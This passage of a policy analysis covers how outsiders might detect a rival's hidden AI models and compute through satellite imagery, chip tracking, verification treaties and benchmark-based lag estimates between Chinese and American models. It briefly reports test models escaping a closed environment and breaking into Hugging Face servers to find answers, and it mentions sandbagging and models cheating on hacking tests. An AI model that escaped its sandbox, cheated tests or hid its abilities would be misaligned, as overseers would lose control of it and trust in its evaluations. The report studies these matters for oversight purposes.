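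Model 2 scored 62.8% on a newer measure of how far a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, according to thezvi. Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Model 2's lead looks substantial, but Mythos 5 scored lower than the earlier Mythos Preview, so a difference of a few points may not mean much.

All these figures come from one American company reporting on itself. A rival with fewer chips would probably get less out of the same hidden model, so anyone who claims that a secret Chinese model is already widening its lead over the public ones has to explain where the computing power comes from.

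### What internal use gives away

Running an internal model for thousands of researchers takes chips and electricity, but an outsider can't detect it by looking for data centres that are busier than a company's customers can explain. Every leading developer has such data centres, because it uses most of its computing for experiments. An outsider also can't tell whether a company that turns users away has too few chips or has reserved many of them for an internal model.

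Power measurements can reveal more about training than about use. During training, chips alternate about once a second between calculating at high power and exchanging data at low power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) cites an experiment in which a probe clamped around a chip's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. The pattern is harder to detect at a whole building's meter, and some ways of disguising it defeat the probe. Even a perfect reading could not expose secret use of a finished model, because the chip does the same kind of work whether the model is answering a company's own staff or its customers.

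Unreleased models sometimes leave traces on other people's computers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a pre-release model in what it thought was a closed environment. The models broke out and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test. According to Fortune, OpenAI did not know about the intrusion for a week. In principle, Hugging Face could have found evidence of the unreleased model before OpenAI learned of the intrusion.

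A run of intrusions through previously unknown software flaws might suggest that a state has a strong secret model, but it would not be conclusive, because skilled people and public models also find such flaws. A period without such intrusions would be even less informative, since the state might be saving the flaws it had found for a war.

People are another source of evidence. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which looks at how open sources could reveal AI systems escaping control, lists job advertisements, changes in safety staff on professional networks, company filings, and executives who begin to call their work "AI-driven" instead of "AI-assisted". It treats these as reasons to look more closely, because outsiders still see much less than what happens inside. But a model is useful for research only if researchers use it, and each new user might talk, change jobs or leave a draft where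 others can find it. Limiting a secret model to fewer people would reduce the risk of leaks, but the model would then speed up less work.

### Monitoring that rivals could agree to

States could learn more about each other's AI programs if they let each other check them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how this might work between governments that expect each other to cheat. Verification would start with the chips rather than a search for secret buildings. Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Alternatively, each chip's rough location could be verified by how quickly it responded to servers in known places, provided nobody could extract the secret key it used to identify itself.

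The next step is to find out what the chips are doing. An operator would keep a register of its work, and inspectors would re-run samples of that work in a data centre both sides trusted. If the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a large training run, the operator could show that it had not carried one out. Scher and Thiergart also favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips with fast internal links and a very slow external link could answer questions in text but could not usefully join a large training run.

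These checks are better at catching the training of a new model than the use of an existing one. A secret model could keep helping researchers while running on one of those groups of 128 chips, because the limit is meant to allow that kind of work. To catch it, inspectors would have to know about every running copy of every model. One way to track copies is to keep a model's weights in one data centre and watch it closely. Governments could also test each other's models on secure hardware that keeps the weights private, but they would need proof that the model they were testing was the one in use, not a weaker substitute.

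Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower protections to work for many kinds of claims, and neither needs a new type of chip. Most of their other methods would take years of research, and they all need some cooperation from the country under inspection.

Companies could disclose more without a treaty. Charnock and colleagues want them to report what share of their internal computing goes to models used for sensitive work such as AI research, how long those models work without human direction, and how they score on standard research tests at least every 90 days. Reports of chips and staff shifting towards internal use could show outsiders how fast AI was taking over research, but they could also alarm competitors into speeding up their own programs. Under the proposal, companies would therefore publish summaries and give sensitive details only to regulators and other trusted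 parties.

Laws in California and New York already require developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage the risks of internal use and to report on those risks, by default every three months. Delaney and colleagues point out that the companies still have wide discretion over what to include. A foreign government can read the public parts but has to take them on trust.

### The view from Beijing

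Analysts in Beijing already knew from Mythos Preview that the best American model could be hidden from them. In August they learned from Anthropic's report that Model 2 existed too. The report covered events only up to 15 July, so they could not use it to rule out that a stronger model existed by the time they read it.

A rival's analysts can learn more from American disclosures than the law guarantees. Thezvi credits Anthropic with revealing a good deal in the report that it did not have to. However, admitting to one hidden model raises the minimum estimate of what a company has without setting a maximum, and a suspicious reader can always ask what else the company left out.

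Testing American models is also becoming harder for Chinese analysts. Chhabra says the American government wants versions of the most capable models with fewer safeguards to go only to users it knows and trusts. If a request looks like distillation, Fable 5 passes it to a weaker model, and a long series of test questions from China might look like distillation too. American analysts, by contrast, can download Kimi K3 and examine it for as long as they like, at least while Chinese companies keep publishing their models' weights.

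## Whether a whole project could stay hidden

At the end of January 2025, the Financial Times described satellite images of an enormous military construction site southwest of Beijing that intelligence analysts had reportedly nicknamed Beijing Military City. Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, later suggested that the site could hide a huge data centre for developing AGI. He offered this as a personal opinion in his newsletter post *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*. He said he had found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, though his review was preliminary and he is not a specialist. He added that a government committed to a secret program would try to hide any evidence.

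### From cranes to a data centre

Construction Briefing's *China embarks on construction of vast new military complex* (2025) describes Planet Labs satellite pictures of a site covering about six square kilometres (1,500 acres). Asia Times reports that at least 100 cranes were working there and that reporters could not get close. According to AsiaNews (2025), construction began in mid-2024 with deep holes, which military experts thought were for hardened bunkers.

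Observers have seen the size, the cranes, the holes and the secrecy. The experts inferred the bunkers from the holes, and Webster inferred a possible data centre from the underground work, the size and the secrecy. The table gives a rough likelihood ratio for each feature.

| Feature | If the site is only a command complex | If it also hides a data centre | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six square kilometres of land | Expected of a very large headquarters | Expected | About 1 |
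| Tight security | Expected | Expected | About 1 |
| Deep excavations | Expected, for bunkers | Expected, to hide the chips | About 1 |
| A lake nearby | Coincidence | Useful for cooling | Slightly above 1 |
| No sign of large-scale computing | Expected | Possible, if well hidden | Below 1 |

Webster overstates the significance of the Beijing site's size. He writes that it is far bigger than Meta's planned 92-acre campus in Louisiana. Epoch AI measured that campus at 11 square kilometres, or about 2,700 acres, nearly twice the size of the Beijing site, so Webster's 92-acre figure may cover only the buildings. A data centre doesn't need as much land as the Beijing site has. The main buildings at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, take up 0.36 square kilometres and would fit into 6% of the Beijing site, but also on many other military bases.

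Webster is right that a military headquarters would provide good cover, because nobody would wonder about the guards. But a planner who wanted secrecy might also avoid a place that foreign analysts already watch. Overall, these features should barely change a reader's estimate. A power line far larger than a headquarters needs, or deliveries of AI servers, would be much better evidence of a hidden project.

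### What a large site gives away

Large data centres are hard to build unnoticed. The Abilene site will need as much electricity as Seattle, a few thousand construction workers and about two years of building, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. It will cost $32 billion. A smaller hidden project would still need a lot of power. An H100 chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts.

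Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands on the roof or around the building. According to TechSpot, researchers at Epoch AI use satellite images of this equipment to identify the type of cooling, count the units and the fans on each, and measure the fans' diameters. A model then converts these measurements into an estimate of the site's power use. The estimate can be off by as much as a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn, which a photograph doesn't show.

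Even an estimate this rough can contradict a large claim. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that xAI's Colossus 2 data centre was operating as the world's first gigawatt training cluster. According to 3DTested, satellite images suggested that it had only 350 megawatts of cooling. Even if the true figure were twice as high, the site could cool only 700 megawatts.

Finding a site is harder than measuring one. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI discovers data centres through news reports, satellite images and its own earlier research, then studies permits and company disclosures. A secret site would have no press release, and any permit might describe it as something else. Epoch AI's dataset concentrates on the largest sites. *Largest AI Data Center* estimates that at the end of March 2026 the dataset covered 5.2 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents, or 26%. Most of the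 rest is at sites that are smaller or not yet catalogued, rather than secret, so a site's absence from the list is almost no evidence that it doesn't exist.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI has not published detailed instructions for reading the images. Other analysts would therefore find it hard to repeat the work on a country with fewer public permits. But they can study a Chinese site once they know where it is. For example, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 report on Huawei's data centre at Horinger, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe as one of China's largest.

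Intelligence agencies' sharper cameras and infrared sensors make some disguises less useful. Webster suggests that the lake near the Beijing site could cool a data centre and partly mask its heat. This would remove the need for rows of fans, but the heat would still have to leave through the water's surface. Three hundred megawatts of heat spread over one square kilometre of water would probably keep the lake several degrees warmer than others nearby.

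People can also give a project away. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A similar silence from well-known AI researchers would be suspicious, though many companies now publish little anyway. Defectors and intercepted conversations can reveal what a building is for, which photographs often can't. Outsiders can't reliably estimate the chance of such a leak. Biopreparat's roughly 30,000 staff kept its real scale secret for years before one of them defected.

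### Splitting the project up

A state could make a project less conspicuous by spreading it over many ordinary-looking buildings. Webster argues that a project to build AGI would want a single campus, because the chips exchange data constantly during training and distance slows that exchange. This is a good argument about efficiency, but a state that cared more about secrecy might accept slower training. Developers can also reduce the slowdown by letting each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before combining the results. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centres in 2023.

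Splitting a project does not always make it harder to find, because each extra site is another chance for discovery. If outsiders have a chance d of finding each of n sites, and the searches are independent, then:

chance of finding at least one site = 1 − (1 − d)^n

Suppose analysts would have a 90% chance of finding a single 140-megawatt site. The rival could instead split the same capacity across twenty 7-megawatt sites.

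| Chance of finding each small site | Chance of finding at least one of twenty |
|---|---|
| 2% | 33% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 11% | 90% |
| 20% | 99% |

Splitting the project across twenty small sites helps the rival only if each site is less than about 11% likely to attract attention. That is plausible, because a building that uses 7 megawatts looks like thousands of other data centres and factories. An analyst might photograph all twenty without recognising any of them. The rival could also avoid new buildings by renting space in commercial data centres and running the secret work beside ordinary customers' websites.

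Discovering one site would at first reveal only a twentieth of the project. But it could show analysts what the other sites look like, as Corona's photographs of the Soviet missile test range did in 1961. The rival could prevent that by making every site different, but this would take more designers and contractors, and so add more people who might leak the secret.

### Following the chips from the factory

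Some verification researchers would rather track chips than search for buildings, because a project needs the same number of chips whether it has one site or twenty. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains how this might work under an agreement between the United States and China. Auditors in the few factories that make advanced AI chips could check that every new chip went to a licensed buyer. Nvidia's and TSMC's customer records would help them trace the chips already sold. If inspectors found fewer chips than the factories had made, they would know that some were missing but not where they were.

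Outsiders can do some of this without an agreement. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for C4ADS, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records to trace restricted Nvidia chips to their likely users in China. It also examined who owns a company that had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the US Commerce Department track sales of American chips and that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without a rival's cooperation.

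Buying chips can leave traces even when a spy agency organises it. Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026) describes a report that China's Ministry of State Security had set up a working group under its chief, Chen Yixin. The group reportedly helps Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips and collects intelligence on the industry's supply chains. If the report is accurate, it is evidence that China is willing to hide chip purchases but can't hide all of them. It doesn't show what share stays hidden, because the press can't report a campaign that never leaks.

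Chip tracking has two large gaps. First, estimates of the chips already smuggled into China vary severalfold, so an auditor who started today would not know how many were missing. Second, about a third of China's compute comes from Chinese suppliers, by ChinaTalk's count, and foreign auditors cannot inspect their factories or read their customer records unless Beijing agrees. Satellite searches don't require Beijing's permission, so outsiders will probably have to keep looking for sites even if chip records would make a better inventory.

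An analyst in Beijing can use American permits, court cases and company filings, which make buildings in the United States easier to identify than buildings in China. But missing chips would be much harder to notice, because the United States has about 72% of the world's AI compute, or roughly 14.5 million H100e in March 2026. A hidden project with 500,000 H100e would take about 3% of the American total, compared with 18% of ChinaTalk's estimate for China.

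### Modelling a covert project

*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, estimates how much compute a secret project could obtain. In the scenario's main plan, Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development. They keep nearly all AI chips in data centres that the other side can audit. China, expecting the deal, could start diverting chips a year earlier. *AI 2040* estimates with 80% confidence that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute before the United States had unambiguous evidence.

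These shares are small, but the scenario assumes about 200 million H100e worldwide at the start of 2029.

| Case | Share of world compute | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | 0.1% | 200,000 |
| Covert project in the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Median, before allowing for detection | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| High end of the range | 1.4% | 2.8 million |

At the high end, the hidden project alone would have as much compute as ChinaTalk estimated for all of China at the end of 2025. Even if inspectors found almost everything, they could miss a project larger than any that exists today. Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed some of the writing, uses 1.5% for the share inspectors would miss, slightly above the high end. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of an interview about the plan, similarly put about 99% of the relevant compute in large data centres that governments could declare.

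*Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) treats a covert project as a fairly small concern because the legal projects would be so much larger. It estimates that a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that each leading laboratory had before the deal. It also estimates that an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do AI research and rapidly build better successors, would run six times slower with a tenth of the compute (80% interval: 3.5 to 8 times). If the same relationship holds at smaller amounts of compute, a thirtieth would make it about 14 times slower, with a range from 6 to 22. An explosion that would have taken a leading laboratory one year would then take the covert project about 14 years, which fits Astral Codex Ten's figure of more than a decade, but it would take only about six years at the fast end of the range.

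The hidden project would also benefit from other people's work, since Plan A makes all AI research public. Plan A therefore calls for legal progress to come mainly from adding chips, because a secret project can use published algorithms but not the chips added to legal projects.

They estimate about a 10% chance that such a project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. This differs from the chance that it would stay hidden, because a project could also escape detection but make too little progress to reach that level. They consider a breakdown of the deal far more likely, at around 50%. In their replies to readers, they give no single figure for the time to detection, but expect to be very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. Part of that confidence rests on lie detectors and other checks that would first have to be developed. Without these checks,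 they still think discovery is very likely, but are less sure.

Larsen acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. The timing of detection also matters. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson objects that Plan A lets each side build up a huge stock of chips that it could quickly turn to forbidden research if the deal failed. The plan tries to deter this by letting each side destroy the other's data centres, which would stand in third countries. The threat works only if each side can detect a violation quickly and reliably. Proof that arrived two years late might come after the violator had gained a decisive lead.

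A more basic objection, raised by readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement, is that someone might discover an algorithm so efficient that a dangerous model could run on modest hardware. Neither chip records nor satellites would then reveal the project. Replying to one version of this objection, an author pointed out that such jumps have been rare at levels of compute far below the frontier. That answer is reasonable for the next few years, but less so for a plan that lasts until 2040. Another participant pointed out that if both governments knew of such an algorithm, each could secretly break the deal.

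Other readers thought the authors worried too much. One put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at over 70% in a world alarmed enough to have already dismantled much of its chip industry. The same reader believed that most AI chips fail after about five years, so a hidden project would have to keep smuggling in replacements. If so, it would risk discovery again every few years, although a patient enough government could stockpile chips in advance.

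These detection chances don't apply directly to a worst-case estimate made today, because they assume an agreement that provides for audited factories, licensed buyers and inspectors, and no such agreement exists. The hidden project would still progress more slowly, because its speed depends on how many chips it has, whether or not anyone inspects the rest. A state also has less reason to hide an entire project when no treaty forbids one, since it can train a secret model in a known data centre.

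### When several checks fail together

To verify an agreement, inspectors have to confirm that the declared chips are doing permitted work and find out whether there are undeclared ones. Verification researchers have proposed six layers of checks for large-scale AI. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblower programs. The researchers describe the layers as largely independent, so one can still catch a violation if another fails. Many of the devices do not exist yet, and nobody has tested them against a determined cheat.

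If each of the six layers had a 50% chance of catching a covert project, and the layers were independent, all six would miss it only once in 64 times. But the first three layers work only on chips that inspectors know about. A project using smuggled chips would evade all three, leaving only the checks that rely on people. Those could also fail together if the rival were good at keeping its staff silent. The table shows how much this affects the estimate of the analyst who began with a 20% chance of a secret program.

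| Assumption | Chance that every check misses the project | What remains of the 20% prior after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| All six layers are independent | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| The three chip-based layers cannot detect unregistered chips | 12.5% | 3% |
| In addition, there is a 20% chance that the rival can silence everyone | 30% | 7% |

Every row has the same number of layers. Adding a seventh device to registered chips would not improve the last two rows, but adding a check that fails for a different reason, such as a factory audit, would.

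One disguise can also defeat several of the searches that outsiders can make by themselves. In one branch of *AI 2040*, China builds a covert project under a hydroelectric dam. The dam could supply electricity without a new power line and water for cooling without rows of fans, which would remove two of the best clues. The project would still need chips and staff. If analysts want a search that finds nothing to count as evidence against a hidden project, they should ask which disguise would defeat the most searches, and then fund a search that this disguise would not affect.

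### What more certainty costs

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so each side would need to inspect some suspicious sites. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) observes that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, not the results of a technical calculation. The two sides never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

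If there had been 70 unexplained tremors in a year and inspectors had chosen among them at random, seven inspections would have had a one in ten chance of catching a single secret test, and three would have had about a one in 23 chance. Good intelligence about where to look would have improved those odds, but neither number of inspections would have brought certainty.

Daley considers a possible agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a set amount of computation. He assumes that both want early warning of what the other is doing, not a limit on it. His main argument is that solving one verification problem can make another worse. Closer monitoring gives a government more assurance, but it also reveals technical secrets and weaknesses that a rival could exploit. If the parties limit monitoring to protect those secrets, more doubt remains, and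 domestic opponents can use that doubt to demand closer monitoring. Better AI tools for analysing the records do not remove this conflict, because they help inspectors both detect cheating and extract secrets from the same data.

Adding checks is a difficult way to disprove a worst-case estimate. Removing the last few percentage points of doubt is likely to require the most intrusive inspections, which the other side has the most reason to refuse. A refusal is only weak evidence of cheating, since an honest government would also want to protect its secrets.

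Daley notes that hardware could use cryptography to confirm how chips have been used without revealing the training process, so a program could reassure its rivals while exposing less of its work. Such tools are not ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors, satellites and similar means. This would be expensive, but it would make cheating easier to notice, because a large data centre that was supposed to be off would give off heat if someone were using it.

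Daley also accepts that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. If a large lead in AI would bring lasting dominance, the leader would have little reason to join even a system of mutual warning. Its rivals would then have to rely on what they could learn without its permission, from satellites, chip sales and defectors.

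## Which observations could put a ceiling on an estimate

Outsiders can observe at least seven things without a rival's permission. The table shows whether each one puts a ceiling or a floor on an estimate, how soon outsiders learn anything from it, and how a rival could fake or evade it.

| Observable | Ceiling or floor | How soon outsiders learn of it | How a rival could fake or evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
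| Chip supply | Ceiling on physical compute | Months for sales figures, often years for smuggling cases | Smuggle chips or buy them through shell companies |
| Power and cooling | Ceiling for a site that outsiders have found | During construction | Split the project among small sites |
| Tests of released models | Floor | Days to weeks after release | Hold back the best model, or train the released one for well-known tests |
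| Prices and rationing of AI services | Neither alone, only a hint of how many chips serve customers | Days | Slow the service on purpose, or subsidise it |
| Renting of foreign chips | Floor on rented compute | Months, through company filings or the press | Rent through companies in third countries |
| Hiring and publications | Floor on the skills and methods a developer has | Months | Stop publishing, or advertise jobs that do not exist |
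| Human sources | Either, depending on what the person saw | Unpredictable, sometimes many years | Keep teams apart, or send false defectors |

Chip supply is the only observable here that routinely puts a ceiling on estimates of a rival's whole program, including the parts nobody has found. A power estimate can do this only for sites that outsiders already know about. Rental records could put a ceiling on estimates of rented compute if every cloud company named its customers, but they don't.

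Tests of released models give a firm floor, because a rival can hide ability much more cheaply than it can fake it.

Job advertisements and human sources can reveal things that satellites can't. Part of Lambert's (2026) podcast *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* covers what job postings reveal about Chinese laboratories. Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, suggests that staff at American companies may be tracking "compute multipliers", which measure how much compute a new method saves. Someone who had seen a rival's multipliers could report its secret efficiency lead directly. But that person might be lying, as the informant Curveball did about Iraqi biological weapons, so analysts would need to check the account against evidence about the rival's chips or test scores.

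### How test scores become months

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) both test Chinese models and publish the results. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI 2026).

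CAISI's method resembles item response theory, which psychologists use to compare students who sit an exam. Each model has an ability and each task has a difficulty, and only the difference between them affects the chance of success:

chance of solving the task = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. It should solve 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

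CAISI converted the score into a lag by finding an American model of similar ability, GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. The American frontier had therefore risen by roughly 460 points in eight months, or 58 points a month. CAISI gives V4's score a margin of 28 points either way, which equals only about two weeks at that pace.

The choice of tests matters much more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 was about as good as American models released only two months earlier. CAISI's set included tests DeepSeek had left out, some of them not public. One was PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a software tool in another programming language. V4 scored 44% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On one set of competition mathematics problems, however, V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%.

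CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which V4 did well. Its original choice could still have been biased, but DeepSeek decided what to publish after seeing the results, which is a stronger reason for doubt.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows that a single model can lag by different amounts in different areas. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The model matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cybersecurity. It was therefore about six months behind overall and four months behind in cybersecurity.

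UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports similar results. GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on 70 short tasks that each test a specific skill, and almost seven months behind on a simulated network, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. UK AISI treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. It also thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

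### The joint test of Kimi K3

Before Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, American policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 then beat Anthropic's Fable 5 in a test of building website interfaces. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the usual view of a six- to eight-month lag, and the headline of Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks. But by scaling01's count, K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published.

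UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) one week after the release. They turned off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the most those models could do, and gave K3 two tests.

ExploitBench contains 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets towards turning each flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, and K3 in none.

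The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models finished it in six and seven.

The assessment gives these scores but no lag in months. Chris McGuire, in his interview with the Council on Foreign Relations, said it put K3 "closer to six months" behind in cybersecurity, and he estimated that Chinese models overall were six to eight months behind. An earlier result helps check the cybersecurity figure. In CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5, which was out by the end of April, scored 41% on ExploitBench. K3 scored lower in July, so it was more than two months behind on this test. The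 comparison is rough because GLM-5.2's own score differed by three points between the two reports.

Six months is therefore plausible but imprecise. K3's place on CAISI's chart depends on ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is wider than the other models'. The simulated network also had no one defending it. UK AISI planned to run its usual tests on K3 once the weights were public, but it had published no results by the end of October.

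Averages can also understate the danger. If K3 has a one in ten chance of completing an attack like this, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. UK AISI, summarizing other research, reports that letting models use more computing power changes both their measured ability and how fast the frontier appears to advance. The minimum ability shown in a short test can therefore be well below what the same model could do for a user who gives it more attempts or more computing power.

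The Decoder suggests that K3 may be weaker at hacking than at general tasks because Moonshot trained it on text from Claude, whose safeguards block advanced hacking requests. That would fit K3's results, but GLM-5.2 had a shorter lag in cybersecurity than overall, so the explanation can't apply to every Chinese model.

### Why published lags run from three to nine months

Epoch AI measures China's lag behind the United States on its index by taking the best Chinese score on each day and counting back to the last date when the best American model scored no higher. It treats scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

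Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, because most leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed. Open models were three months behind in October 2025. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found a slightly longer lag the following May. In October 2026, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and put the older GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind.

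| Who measured it | What they compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed models | 3 |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | 3.4 |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Open and closed models | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open models, cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 |
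| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Chinese and American models | 7 on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | 8 |
| Ahmed, November 2026 | Possible future lag | Up to 9 |

Most of this spread comes from differences in measurement. Developers can prepare for public tests, which makes followers look closer to the leader. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may exaggerate the gap if the company hosting the open model runs it badly. Small details of the set-up also affect scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower in CAISI's tests without a special prompt from Z.ai.

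Researchers also measure a lag in months in different ways. From January to May 2026, open models were on average eight points and four months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index. But according to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace eight points take about seven months. Both figures can be right, because the leader advances in jumps. If the leader gained eight points in a single release four months ago, its score just before that release was the same as the rival's score now. A rival moving at the average pace would still need about seven months to reach the leader's present score. The longer figure is therefore the better estimate of how soon the rival could match today's best model.

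The measured lag also depends on when it is measured. Suppose a rival's new model is four months behind when it comes out, and the rival releases nothing better for six months. If the leader keeps improving steadily, the lag grows to ten months by the next release and averages seven, but a tester who looks only at new models will report four.

Percentages are even harder to interpret because they don't measure time. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7% from Stanford University's annual AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives around 3%, the lowest on record. K3's score on Epoch AI's index was also about 3% below Fable 5's, a five-point difference that corresponds to about four months at the recent pace.

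People can therefore choose an alarming figure from a respectable source, such as three months or 3%, or a reassuring one, such as eight months. Repeated measurements by one tester are a better guide to whether the gap is changing, but different testers' trends also disagree. The lag that UK AISI measured in cybersecurity fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, while Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag for open models grew slightly.

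None of these lags puts a ceiling on an estimate, because a company could have a better model that it hasn't released. It could also train a released model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025 UK AISI published an exercise that compared ten ways of detecting it. Sandbagging makes little sense for skills that attract customers, but a government might want it for hacking skills. Models can also score too high by cheating, which UK AISI found in all its tests of hacking ability.

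### Signs of scarcity

If a laboratory is short of chips, its customers should see slow service, high prices or limits on use. There is little public evidence of this from Chinese laboratories in 2026. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra said that the companies behind K3 and GLM-5.2 were struggling to serve all their users, but he works for a competitor that wants tighter export controls. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 took about 2.5 times as long per task as Fable 5 on one set of office tasks. It attributed the longer times to slow speeds on Moonshot's own service, but also to K3's long answers and large number of steps.

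Prices are ambiguous evidence of how many chips a developer has. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens for K3, which McGuire notes is more than some versions of the American flagship models. But K3 is very large and would be expensive to run even if chips were plentiful. DeepSeek charged so little for V4 Pro that UK AISI estimated an attempt at "The Last Ones" would cost $1.19, compared with roughly $85 for Claude Opus. A low price could mean that DeepSeek had chips to spare, that its model was efficient, or that it was selling at a loss.

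Shortages are also common elsewhere. Bogaart and colleagues report that worldwide demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply, so a laboratory could have twice as many chips as outsiders think and still run short. Suppose 80% of laboratories with the expected number of chips would show signs of scarcity, compared with 60% of those with twice as many. The likelihood ratio is 0.75, so an observer who saw such signs, and had thought there was a 20% chance that the laboratory had twice the expected number of chips, would lower that estimate only to about 16%.

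A company could easily fake a shortage by slowing its service or closing it to new customers for a few weeks. It might do so to persuade Washington that export controls were already working and needed no tightening. But it would lose users if it kept up the pretence for long, and outsiders could test it when the model's weights are public. If other companies run the same model much faster on similar hardware, the model's size isn't the cause of the delay.

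If a state took a third of a laboratory's chips for a covert project, the laboratory's customers would face a real shortage, so the state wouldn't need to stage one. A shortage is weak evidence that a state has few chips in total, and no evidence that it isn't diverting them.

### A combined ceiling

A chip count becomes a ceiling on capability only when combined with a limit on algorithms. Relative effective compute does this in one number:

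relative effective compute = compute ratio × efficiency ratio

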